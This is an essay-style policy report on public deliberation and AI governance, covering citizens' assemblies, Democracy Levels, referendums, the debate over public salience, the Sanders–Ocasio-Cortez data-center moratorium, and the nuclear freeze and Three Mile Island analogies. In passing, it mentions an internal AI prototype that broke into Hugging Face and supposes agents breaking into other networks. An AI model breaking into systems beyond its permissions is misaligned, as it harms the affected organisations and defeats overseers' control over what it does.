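Participants became friendlier to AI in all three exercises that reported a change. They may have learned that AI was less alarming than they had thought, but organizers choose what participants learn. Petit and Oleart, who observed the Belgian panel, report that its more than 40 experts came largely from universities, consulting and business, with none from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organizers thought members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed their choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" this.

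Meta's forum had a control group of 1,108 people, so its researchers could check whether the news had changed opinions. But a control group can't show whether participants heard a fair selection of evidence. To test that, organizers would have to give randomly chosen groups different experts. MediaPost, which covers the advertising industry, took the forum's result as a sign that companies could benefit from ad campaigns that teach consumers about AI.

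The Swiss organizers also had an interest in the outcome. EPFL's AI Center hosted the assembly and supplied the professor who introduced members to the subject. The members then called for lasting public funding of AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. They rated the center's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 and may well have wanted the funding anyway, but their proposal would have been more convincing coming from an assembly whose organizer had nothing to gain.

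Belgium's panel first met 11 weeks after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, too late to affect Europe's main AI law. Its organizers asked for a broad vision rather than recommendations, partly because they feared technical proposals would soon be out of date. Petit and Oleart think the result largely matched existing EU policy. A press release from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, says some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the AI Act. Either way, a message such as "AI must help people without replacing them" contains no specific proposal that a minister could accept or refuse.

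Anthropic's exercise had the clearest effect on a product, though a small one. It was closer to a survey than an assembly, since participants never met to discuss the rules. The Collective Intelligence Project ran another exercise with OpenAI in the same year, in which about 1,000 Americans ranked the AI risks that concerned them most.

In October 2024, Meta held another forum, on AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), the questions were how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. Both are about product design, and participants weren't asked what Meta should do if an agent broke into another company's network.

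None of the exercises in the table covered who may release a dangerous model, or after which tests. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's members called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves, but none of their 20 proposals sets rules for testing frontier models. The 40 members had four days to cover all of AI, which was too little time to get far into any one part of it. An assembly on frontier safety would need a narrower question, such as how much evidence of safety a developer should have before it releases a model that can break into secure systems.

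Advice is also easier to use when someone is about to make the decision it concerns. The Health Foundation, a British charity, held deliberative sessions on AI in healthcare for a national commission that was already preparing recommendations for the medicines regulator. People in the wider consultation wanted checks on AI products to continue after hospitals start using them, according to the regulator's own summary (MHRA (2026)), and the commission could turn that directly into a proposed rule.

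### How much power changes hands

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale called Democracy Levels that measures how much of a decision an authority has handed over to a democratic process. They modeled it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The table applies the scale to a made-up case in which a developer needs a safety threshold for releasing models that can find unknown security flaws.

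| Level | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after hearing a citizens' panel whose advice it may ignore |
| 2 | The panel, unless the company vetoes or amends the result under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The panel, and the company can't veto the result |
| 4 | As at level 3, and a panel meets automatically when a trigger occurs, such as a model passing a hacking test |
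| 5 | As at level 4, and democratic bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues place both Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums at level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 if it had announced in advance how it would accept or reject the public's rules. Belgium's panel, which only gave advice, also fits level 1.

A higher level isn't always an improvement. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post, is at level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind Meta. But the board wasn't designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, including whether participants are well informed and whether an interested party could manipulate them. A binding threshold from a badly informed panel could be more dangerous than good advice that a company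 is free to reject. Companies may also break a promise to obey a panel unless a contract or law binds them to it.

### Ireland's vote on abortion

Ireland gave a citizens' assembly's work on abortion legal force by holding a referendum. From 1983 the Irish constitution gave a fetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life, which ruled out nearly all abortions. For years most leading politicians preferred to avoid the subject.

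1. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chosen to mirror the population, with a Supreme Court judge as chair.
2. The members spent five weekends on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides, and women who had faced the decision.
3. In April 2017 they voted by secret ballot. Sixty-four percent supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, though most of them wanted a time limit.
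4. A committee of members of parliament from several parties examined the recommendations. It proposed repealing the constitutional ban and allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks.
5. The government published an outline of the law it would introduce, so that voters knew what repeal would lead to.
6. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 percent voted for repeal, and parliament passed the law that December.

This arrangement largely meets Lafont's objection. Nobody had to defer to the assembly's 99 members, because voters could reject the change. The referendum campaign also gave the arguments far more publicity than the assembly could have, and voters decided on abortion separately from other issues.

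The assembly's effect on the result is harder to judge, because polls had shown majorities for some loosening of the law before the members met. It may have had more effect on politicians, who learned that people who had heard both sides would support a looser law than most parties had dared to propose.

Voters don't always agree with an assembly's proposals, or with the government's version of them. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care by large majorities. Both were based on a citizens' assembly's recommendations, but the government had changed the wording. In British Columbia, Canada, an assembly designed a new voting system, and 57.7 percent of voters supported it in 2005. The government had required 60 percent, so the old system stayed.

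A referendum would suit questions about AI whose answers might hold for decades, such as whether a public body may block the release of a dangerous model. It would be a poor way to set the score a model must reach on a hacking test, because engineers might need to revise that score within months.

In the United States, an assembly could inform the vote on a state ballot measure. Oregon tried something similar in 2010, when a panel of 24 voters studied a measure for longer mandatory prison sentences and the state printed the panel's findings in the pamphlet it sends to voters. The panel opposed the measure by 21 to 3, but the measure passed with 57 percent of the vote. In a state with a measure on frontier AI, such a panel could at least give voters an account of the evidence written by neither the developers nor their opponents.

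### Landemore's global consultation

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who prefers assemblies chosen by lottery to elected ones, wants to consult people worldwide about AI. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, her 2026 article in the magazine Noema, sets out a three-tier plan.

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it must never do. Within months, AI models combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI and show where regions disagree.
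2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

She would prefer to start with in-person assemblies, but thinks there may not be time. She turns to the companies because they reach so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and in 2025 Anthropic had an AI system interview nearly 81,000 users of its chatbot in one week.

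Landemore admits that the first tier has serious problems. The people who answer may not be representative, and AI models aren't neutral summarizers. When *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries, it found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's. Courts also couldn't enforce the final constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but critics can still cite against them.

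A large number of responses doesn't make up for an unrepresentative sample. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postcard ballots from readers and others on its mailing lists, and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election by a wide margin. A poll of chatbot users would leave out people who avoid chatbots because they distrust AI.

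The evidence on AI summaries is mixed. Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, report experiments in which an AI system drafted statements of common ground for small groups. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups became less divided. But those groups answered one question at a time, and each member could criticize the draft. Nobody can check a summary of 100 million answers in that way. Weinberg warns that if 200 out of 10,000 people raise a particular concern, a summary may put it in a vague category or omit it. On safety, those 200 could be the people who had noticed a real flaw.

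The most reliable parts of Landemore's plan are therefore the slowest. The quick draft could also limit the later stages, because an assembly of a few hundred people might hesitate to reject a text that companies presented as the view of half a billion.

### Do companies gain legitimacy without accountability?

If developers run the consultation, they may get credit for listening without giving anything up. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell explains the problem with an idea from the theorist Hanna Pitkin. A group chosen by lottery resembles the public, so it can supply information about what the public thinks. But the public never authorized the group to act on its behalf, and the group doesn't report back and disbands before anyone can challenge its conclusions.

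Like Cohen and Suzor, Farrell objects that companies choose the questions. He adds that they tend to hand over the ones they would rather not answer themselves, such as how a chatbot should describe disputed politicians. He doesn't think this is simply cynical, because many people who work on these projects believe in them.

Claudia Chwalisz, who leads the organization DemocracyNext, asks whether a process can ever oversee the company that commissioned it. According to the organization's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she also objects that some company exercises took place only online, used narrow samples and screened out people who knew nothing about AI. She still considers the exercises useful building blocks. Petit and Oleart similarly accuse governments of "citizenwashing", or using citizens to approve policies that officials and industry have already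 settled.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that developers know more about their systems than legislators do and can act faster, and that some governments are undemocratic. They also think a public scale makes it harder for a company to exaggerate how much power it has shared. These are good reasons for companies to consult the public, but they support moving beyond level 1, where the company can still ignore everything it hears.

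Another defense is that consultation rebuilds trust. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues that Americans distrust both AI and the institutions in charge of it, and that a public role in shaping the technology would ease their anxiety and increase its use. Rose works at IBM but writes in a personal capacity. His argument partly supports the critics, because if consultation makes people more comfortable with AI even when a company ignores their advice, the company can benefit without acting on it.

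Landemore points out that public input can also improve a product. In some areas, the model that Anthropic trained on the public's rules gave less biased answers than its standard model. But this success didn't oblige Anthropic to ask the public again, and a small internal team wrote the new constitution it published for its chatbot in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

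Advice that a company may ignore is still better than no advice, unless it makes legislators think the problem is under control. No study has tested whether company consultations delay AI laws, but it is reasonable to suspect that they do, because companies in other industries have voluntarily improved their practices to avoid regulation.

A developer could answer much of this criticism by giving up control of the process before it starts. An independent body would choose the question and the experts, and the company would promise to reply to each recommendation by a fixed date. For example, OpenAI could have asked a panel in 2025 how reliably a model must stay within its permissions to be released, then published GPT-6.1 Astra's test results next to the panel's answer.

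## Does more public attention make AI safety policy better?

Public attention helps most when people want to stop a bad law or push companies into a deal. It helps much less with producing exact rules, such as which tests a model must pass before release. AI campaigners disagree about what follows from this. Some want to keep frontier safety out of election campaigns for now, while others think no strict rules will pass without a mass movement.

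### The case for staying quiet

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that, for some rules, advocates of AI regulation lose ground when voters care more about AI. Advocates often assume that greater voter concern always helps them.

1. AI affects people through complicated systems such as the labor market, so voters can't easily see what it has caused.
2. Once AI is a mass issue, people will blame it for troubles that have other causes. If unemployment rises for any reason, many voters will put it down to AI.
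3. Politicians fit a new issue into the message they already have. Bernie Sanders has campaigned against corporate power for decades, so he treats AI as another case of it.
4. What passes then depends more on the economy and the public mood than on whether the policy is any good.
5. Some policies do harm if legislators get the details wrong, so experts and legislators should settle them before the public arrives.

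Leicht puts frontier safety in this last group. For example, suppose a law made it very hard to release a new model but didn't cover internal use. The developer might keep its most capable model for its own staff, and outsiders could then learn even less about it.

He doesn't want to keep every AI issue out of public debate. Congress won't redistribute large sums to displaced workers unless voters demand it, so he advises people to prepare good proposals that politicians can adopt when that demand comes. But on frontier safety, he wants the industry and its critics to spend their political money steering candidates toward other subjects.

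Leicht admits that this would delay the public's say, and writes that the worry keeps him up at night. He argues that representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during the term voters gave them, and that voters should then judge their record. He would give them at least until the run-up to the 2028 presidential election.

This is a reasonable account of representative government, but it depends on voters being able to see what politicians have done. Politicians who have kept a subject quiet for two years have little reason to publicize what they did about it, and business usually gets its way on issues that voters ignore. Leicht's plan also gives donors a role that he doesn't defend in his answer. If AI companies and safety groups pay to keep candidates off the subject, unelected donors decide when voters hear about it.

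His plan also depends on the public attention he wants to delay. He tells companies to compromise now because populists may impose something worse later, but that warning will only persuade companies if someone is stirring up the populists.

### The case for a movement

In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Kuperman doubts that politicians will ever adopt strict AI rules just because someone has explained the danger to them. He gives three examples of Congress failing to act. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. Since 1999, more Americans have favored ending the Cuban embargo than keeping it, but it is still in place. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, yet the Environmental Protection Agency didn't ban the main remaining type until 2024. Kuperman concludes that Congress can't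 be relied on to pass even popular laws unless its members fear losing their seats.

AI companies can also keep releasing models during quiet negotiations, so a developer that dislikes every proposal can avoid them all by prolonging the talks. Kuperman adds that the industry will spend heavily on elections whether or not its critics do.

But Kuperman's asbestos example partly supports Leicht. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal court threw out most of the ban two years later because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option, as a 1976 law required. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, in a chemical safety law that passed the House by 403 to 12. Legislators had negotiated the law for years with the chemical industry, which wanted a national standard because states were writing their own. Most voters never heard of it. So a badly worded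 requirement delayed regulation for decades, and negotiations that drew little public attention removed it. Kuperman can fairly object that 25 years was a long time to wait.

A second LessWrong post, Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, argues that a president could use existing powers to slow AI development without waiting for Congress. Herd expects every nominee to sound cautious about AI by the general election, sincerely or not, so the real choice would come in the primaries. Campaigners have until the end of 2027 to find or persuade candidates.

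Readers objected to both posts.

- AI matters too little to voters. One reader cited a poll in which AI didn't appear among people's top issues at all, and predicted that it would decide few primary votes. Herd conceded that he should have written conditionally, but he thinks opinion could shift as suddenly as it did before the COVID lockdowns.
- Politicians have met many groups who each believe that their own cause outweighs everything else, and have learned to ignore them. The reader who made this point advised campaigners to talk about harms that have already happened to real people.
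- No suitable candidate exists. Another reader went through the leading contenders and found none who clearly combined a real chance of winning, concern about extinction and a wish to avoid an arms race.
- Long shots waste effort. Kuperman wants Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, to run for president. A reader compared a plan with a 10 percent chance of persuading the eventual winner to a plan with a 1 percent chance of electing a committed outsider, and preferred persuasion.

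Kuperman replied to the last objection by arguing that the plans aren't rivals, because politicians will pay attention only once a campaign has shown that voters care. The reader's own numbers would support him even if a campaign had only a small effect on politicians. If an outsider's campaign raised the chance of persuading the winner from 10 to 12 percent, it would achieve more that way than through its 1 percent chance of victory. But the campaign could also lower the chance of persuading the winner, if a humiliating result convinced politicians that AI doesn't affect how people vote.

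Herd's plan has a different weakness, because it relies on the president acting alone. That allows fast action, but fast action can be poorly judged. The June order against Fable 5 was fast, and Herd himself calls the government's reaction to that generation of models capricious. The next president could also undo this one's orders.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, lets us test both arguments. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The Senate bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center in the United States. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts that have the power supply or cooling typical of AI hardware.

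The ban would last until Congress had passed laws to ensure that

- the federal government approves AI products before release,
- AI's economic gains go to workers, with policies to prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth, and
- new data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the local community agrees.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of AI chips and similar hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws.

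In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office described the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez put more weight on present harms. In her office's announcement of the House version (2026), she began with surveillance by immigration authorities and sexual deepfakes. The table lists the dangers named by the sponsors or in the bill, and what a halt to construction would do about each.

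| Danger | Likely effect of a halt to construction |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Less new demand for power, so it would probably help |
| Job losses | Slower adoption if computing runs short, but employers could keep using today's systems |
| Deepfakes and surveillance | Almost none, because existing data centers can run the models |
| Loss of control over AI | Slower growth in the computing available for training, with no limit on training in existing data centers |

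The last effect could be substantial, because developers have relied on ever larger data centers. But they also find ways to do more with the same hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the requirement would halve three times, and a developer could do with its existing data centers what would have taken eight times as much computing at the start. Progress might slow without new hardware for experiments, but it wouldn't stop.

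The laws that would end the moratorium would require approval before release, so Congress could meet every condition in the bill and still leave internal prototypes unexamined, including the one that broke into Hugging Face.

Developers could also build abroad. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about AI for decades and wants an international ban on superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalls telling people who proposed a national halt that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data center in another country. They later added an export provision to their bill, and he thinks his objection may have been the reason. The provision makes the bill much stronger, but it can't stop China from making its own chips. Yudkowsky also argues that a partial halt brings no partial benefit, since stopping 5 percent of AI research would only slightly delay the same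 outcome. People who think the danger is more manageable can value the delay, because researchers could use the time to make models safer.

Critics attacked the bill from opposite sides. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally skeptical of technology regulation, said that none of the fears behind the bill led logically to a halt in construction. Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, suspected that the sponsors had chosen the moratorium first and looked for reasons afterward. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a post by a supporter of a treaty against superintelligence, warns that the moratorium could set back the movement for such a treaty, because much of the opposition to data centers is about water and energy.

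The bill had almost no chance of passing, as AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) noted on the day it appeared. Its defenders mostly value it as a message. A reader of the magazine Asterisk said it might be an attempt to build a coalition. Leicht thinks the safety advocates who helped interest Sanders in their cause got an unsound policy in return, and that it was unsound because of the attention.

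He is right about this bill, but in September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced another, aimed at advanced AI itself, which would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to Sanders's office. It addresses the danger Sanders talks about much more directly, though its wording is broad enough that it might cover models already on sale. The sponsors' summary of the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that GPT-6 Astra might count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

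### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Republican and Democratic voters have moved closer together on AI in general. In 2021, 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025, the figures were 50 and 51 percent. Herd cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by roughly ten to one, with negligible differences between the parties. The institute favors caution, but its result is consistent with Pew's.

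Data centers divide voters more than AI safety does. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to oppose them, and by the end of the 2026 campaign, voters in battleground districts clearly preferred Democrats on the issue. Voters may come to split by party on AI safety too, especially if candidates keep treating the two as one issue.

In Congress, bills with sponsors from both parties tend to be milder. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill for standards on deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore those standards. But strict rules aren't yet a Democratic Party position either. In March, Sanders complained to NOTUS that the party's leaders weren't taking the issue seriously enough (*Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*).

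People can turn against a cause because of who advocates it. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) studied decades of American news coverage of climate change. They found that Republican voters grew more skeptical after Democratic politicians became prominent in the coverage, and concluded that Republicans were partly reacting against those politicians. If Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez become the best-known advocates of AI safety, Republicans who now favor testing could turn against it for the same reason.

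Partisanship also makes rules easier to reverse. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A statute is harder to undo, but later Congresses can still repeal or weaken it. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked federal domestic programs created from 1971 to 2003 and found that changes in the party makeup of Congress strongly affected how long a program lasted and how much money it got.

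A partisan law can survive if enough people would notice losing it. No Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act in 2010, but by 2017, when Republicans tried to repeal much of it, millions of people had insurance through it. The attempt failed by one vote in the Senate. Few people would notice losing a testing rule for AI models, because nobody can point to an accident it prevented. Such a rule therefore needs support from both parties more than most laws do.

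### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She made the proposal simple and mutual because she thought the public had tired of technical campaigns against single weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, which presents the freeze movement as a model for AI campaigners, reports that 59 percent of voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts approved a freeze measure that November.

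On 12 June 1982, about a million people rallied in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Ten states voted on freeze measures that fall, and all but Arizona approved them. California's passed with 52 percent of the vote, although national polls showed 70 percent or more in favor of a freeze. The measures were advisory, because states cannot negotiate arms agreements with the Soviet Union.

The nuclear freeze movement changed votes in Congress. The House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202 in August 1982. After the midterms, in which Democrats gained 26 seats, it passed one by 278 to 149 in 1983. But the resolution was not binding. Within weeks of passing it, the House released money for the new MX missile, and the Senate rejected a freeze that fall.

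In December 1983, shortly after a television film about nuclear war drew some 100 million viewers, 24 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, more than named any other issue. Eleven months later, Reagan carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the nuclear freeze. By then the freeze had become a Democratic cause. Randy Kehler, who had put the first freeze measures on the ballot, regretted working with politicians who had joined the movement mainly to oppose Reagan.

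Historians still dispute whether the movement helped bring about the arms treaties that followed, but it did worry the White House. Reagan's national security adviser wrote that it "should be kept secret" that activists had the administration's attention. In April 1982 Reagan told protesters that he was with them, and the following month he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) concludes that protest helped bring American presidents, including Reagan, into arms talks. The historian Henry Maar, cited in The Nation, goes further and gives public pressure much of the credit for the peace of the late 1980s.

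Skeptics think a nuclear freeze would have been a mistake. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". A freeze in 1982 would have left Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, and the United States would have had no comparable missiles to trade for them. The United States deployed its own from 1983, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy both kinds. By then the movement had faded, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who badly wanted to cut military spending, had taken power.

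There is stronger evidence that the nuclear freeze movement got talks started than that it determined their result. Public pressure made it politically damaging for Reagan to look uninterested in arms control. Negotiators then wrote treaties that differed from a freeze and eventually went further, with both arsenals shrinking by more than 80 percent.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had written a warning that never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

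After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, large protests took place in Washington and New York, and President Carter appointed a 12-person commission with the power to subpoena witnesses. It reported seven months after the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share news of near misses.

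In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with a large improvement in safety. Utilities believed that the public would not tolerate another accident anywhere, so each had a reason to police the others. The institute kept its plant ratings confidential but announced them to the assembled chief executives, which embarrassed those with poor scores. It also had a regulator's backing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty, and the institute's criticism helped to force out the utility's top managers only after that shutdown.

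Opponents of nuclear power also used the new rules to stop plants altogether. Shoreham, on Long Island, cost about $6 billion. Regulators wanted a workable evacuation plan, the county refused to take part in one, and the plant never sold power commercially. In 1989, 53 percent of voters in Sacramento, who owned their utility, chose to close the troubled Rancho Seco plant.

Whether all this made Americans safer depends on what replaced the reactors. Severnini (2017) studied the Tennessee Valley, where tougher inspections led to the shutdown of two nuclear plants in 1985. Coal plants replaced most of the lost power, air pollution rose near them, and babies born in the most affected places weighed less. Protest wasn't the only reason the country relied on coal, since utilities had begun canceling reactors years before the accident as costs rose and demand grew more slowly. But people who feared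 reactors paid little attention to coal smoke, which did more harm.

The rules on training and near misses reduced the danger that had alarmed people. The fights over Shoreham and Rancho Seco could only decide whether each plant would run. The data-center votes of 2026 are much more like those fights than like the work of Carter's commission.

### A freeze for AI

A group called Irreplaceable has adopted the freeze as its model. It called a national walkout for 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, and in the week of 4 December it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, told AP that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation. Aroneanu wants to use public pressure to win that time, whereas Leicht wants the rules in place before the public gets involved.

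Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* gives too simple an account of 1982. It moves straight from a million people in Central Park to Washington and Moscow stepping "back from the brink", but the first treaty to cut their arsenals took another five years. The group's partners for the walkout also look less like the coalition Forsberg wanted. They include the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United, all on the left, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign also had Catholic bishops, retired admirals and campaigners for balanced budgets. Irreplaceable's appeal combines extinction with jobs, children and electricity bills, which may attract more people but also makes it harder to say what would satisfy them.

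A freeze on AI is harder to verify than a freeze on missiles, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't tell what a data center is computing. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way around this, which two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are practically useless for training. Almost no voters will have a view on which operations such a chip should block, but no government would impose the rule on Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, unless a great many voters wanted a pause.

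### Blocking, bargaining and drafting

Public attention is most reliable for blocking a law, because opponents only have to agree that they don't want it. Leicht himself makes this point about the fight over preemption, in which Nashville musicians and people worried about extinction helped defeat a limit on state laws without sharing any other aim. But blocking a bill leaves current law in place, and current law has few binding rules for frontier models. Blocking a bill therefore helps AI safety only when the bill would have removed existing protections.

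Public attention can force companies to accept a deal if they fear something worse and believe the deal will end that threat. Carmakers accepted national pollution standards for these reasons. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is a weak threat because it can't pass. Developers take local bans on data centers more seriously and would make concessions to end them. But frontier safety campaigners can't offer to end the bans, because a town that voted to protect its water supply won't lift its ban just because OpenAI has accepted outside audits.

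A law will be precise only if somebody does the technical work before the public becomes alarmed or soon after. Carter's commission finished in seven months, while people still cared, and it could compel the industry to answer. Leicht is right that voters won't write good testing rules, but legislators rarely pass strict ones unless voters frighten them, as Kuperman argues. A law can be both precise and strict if a draft with sponsors from both parties is ready when the next serious incident happens.

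Legislators can prepare such a draft without much publicity and still keep Leicht's promise that the public will judge the result, if they publish the text, their votes and their meetings with developers well before the 2028 election.
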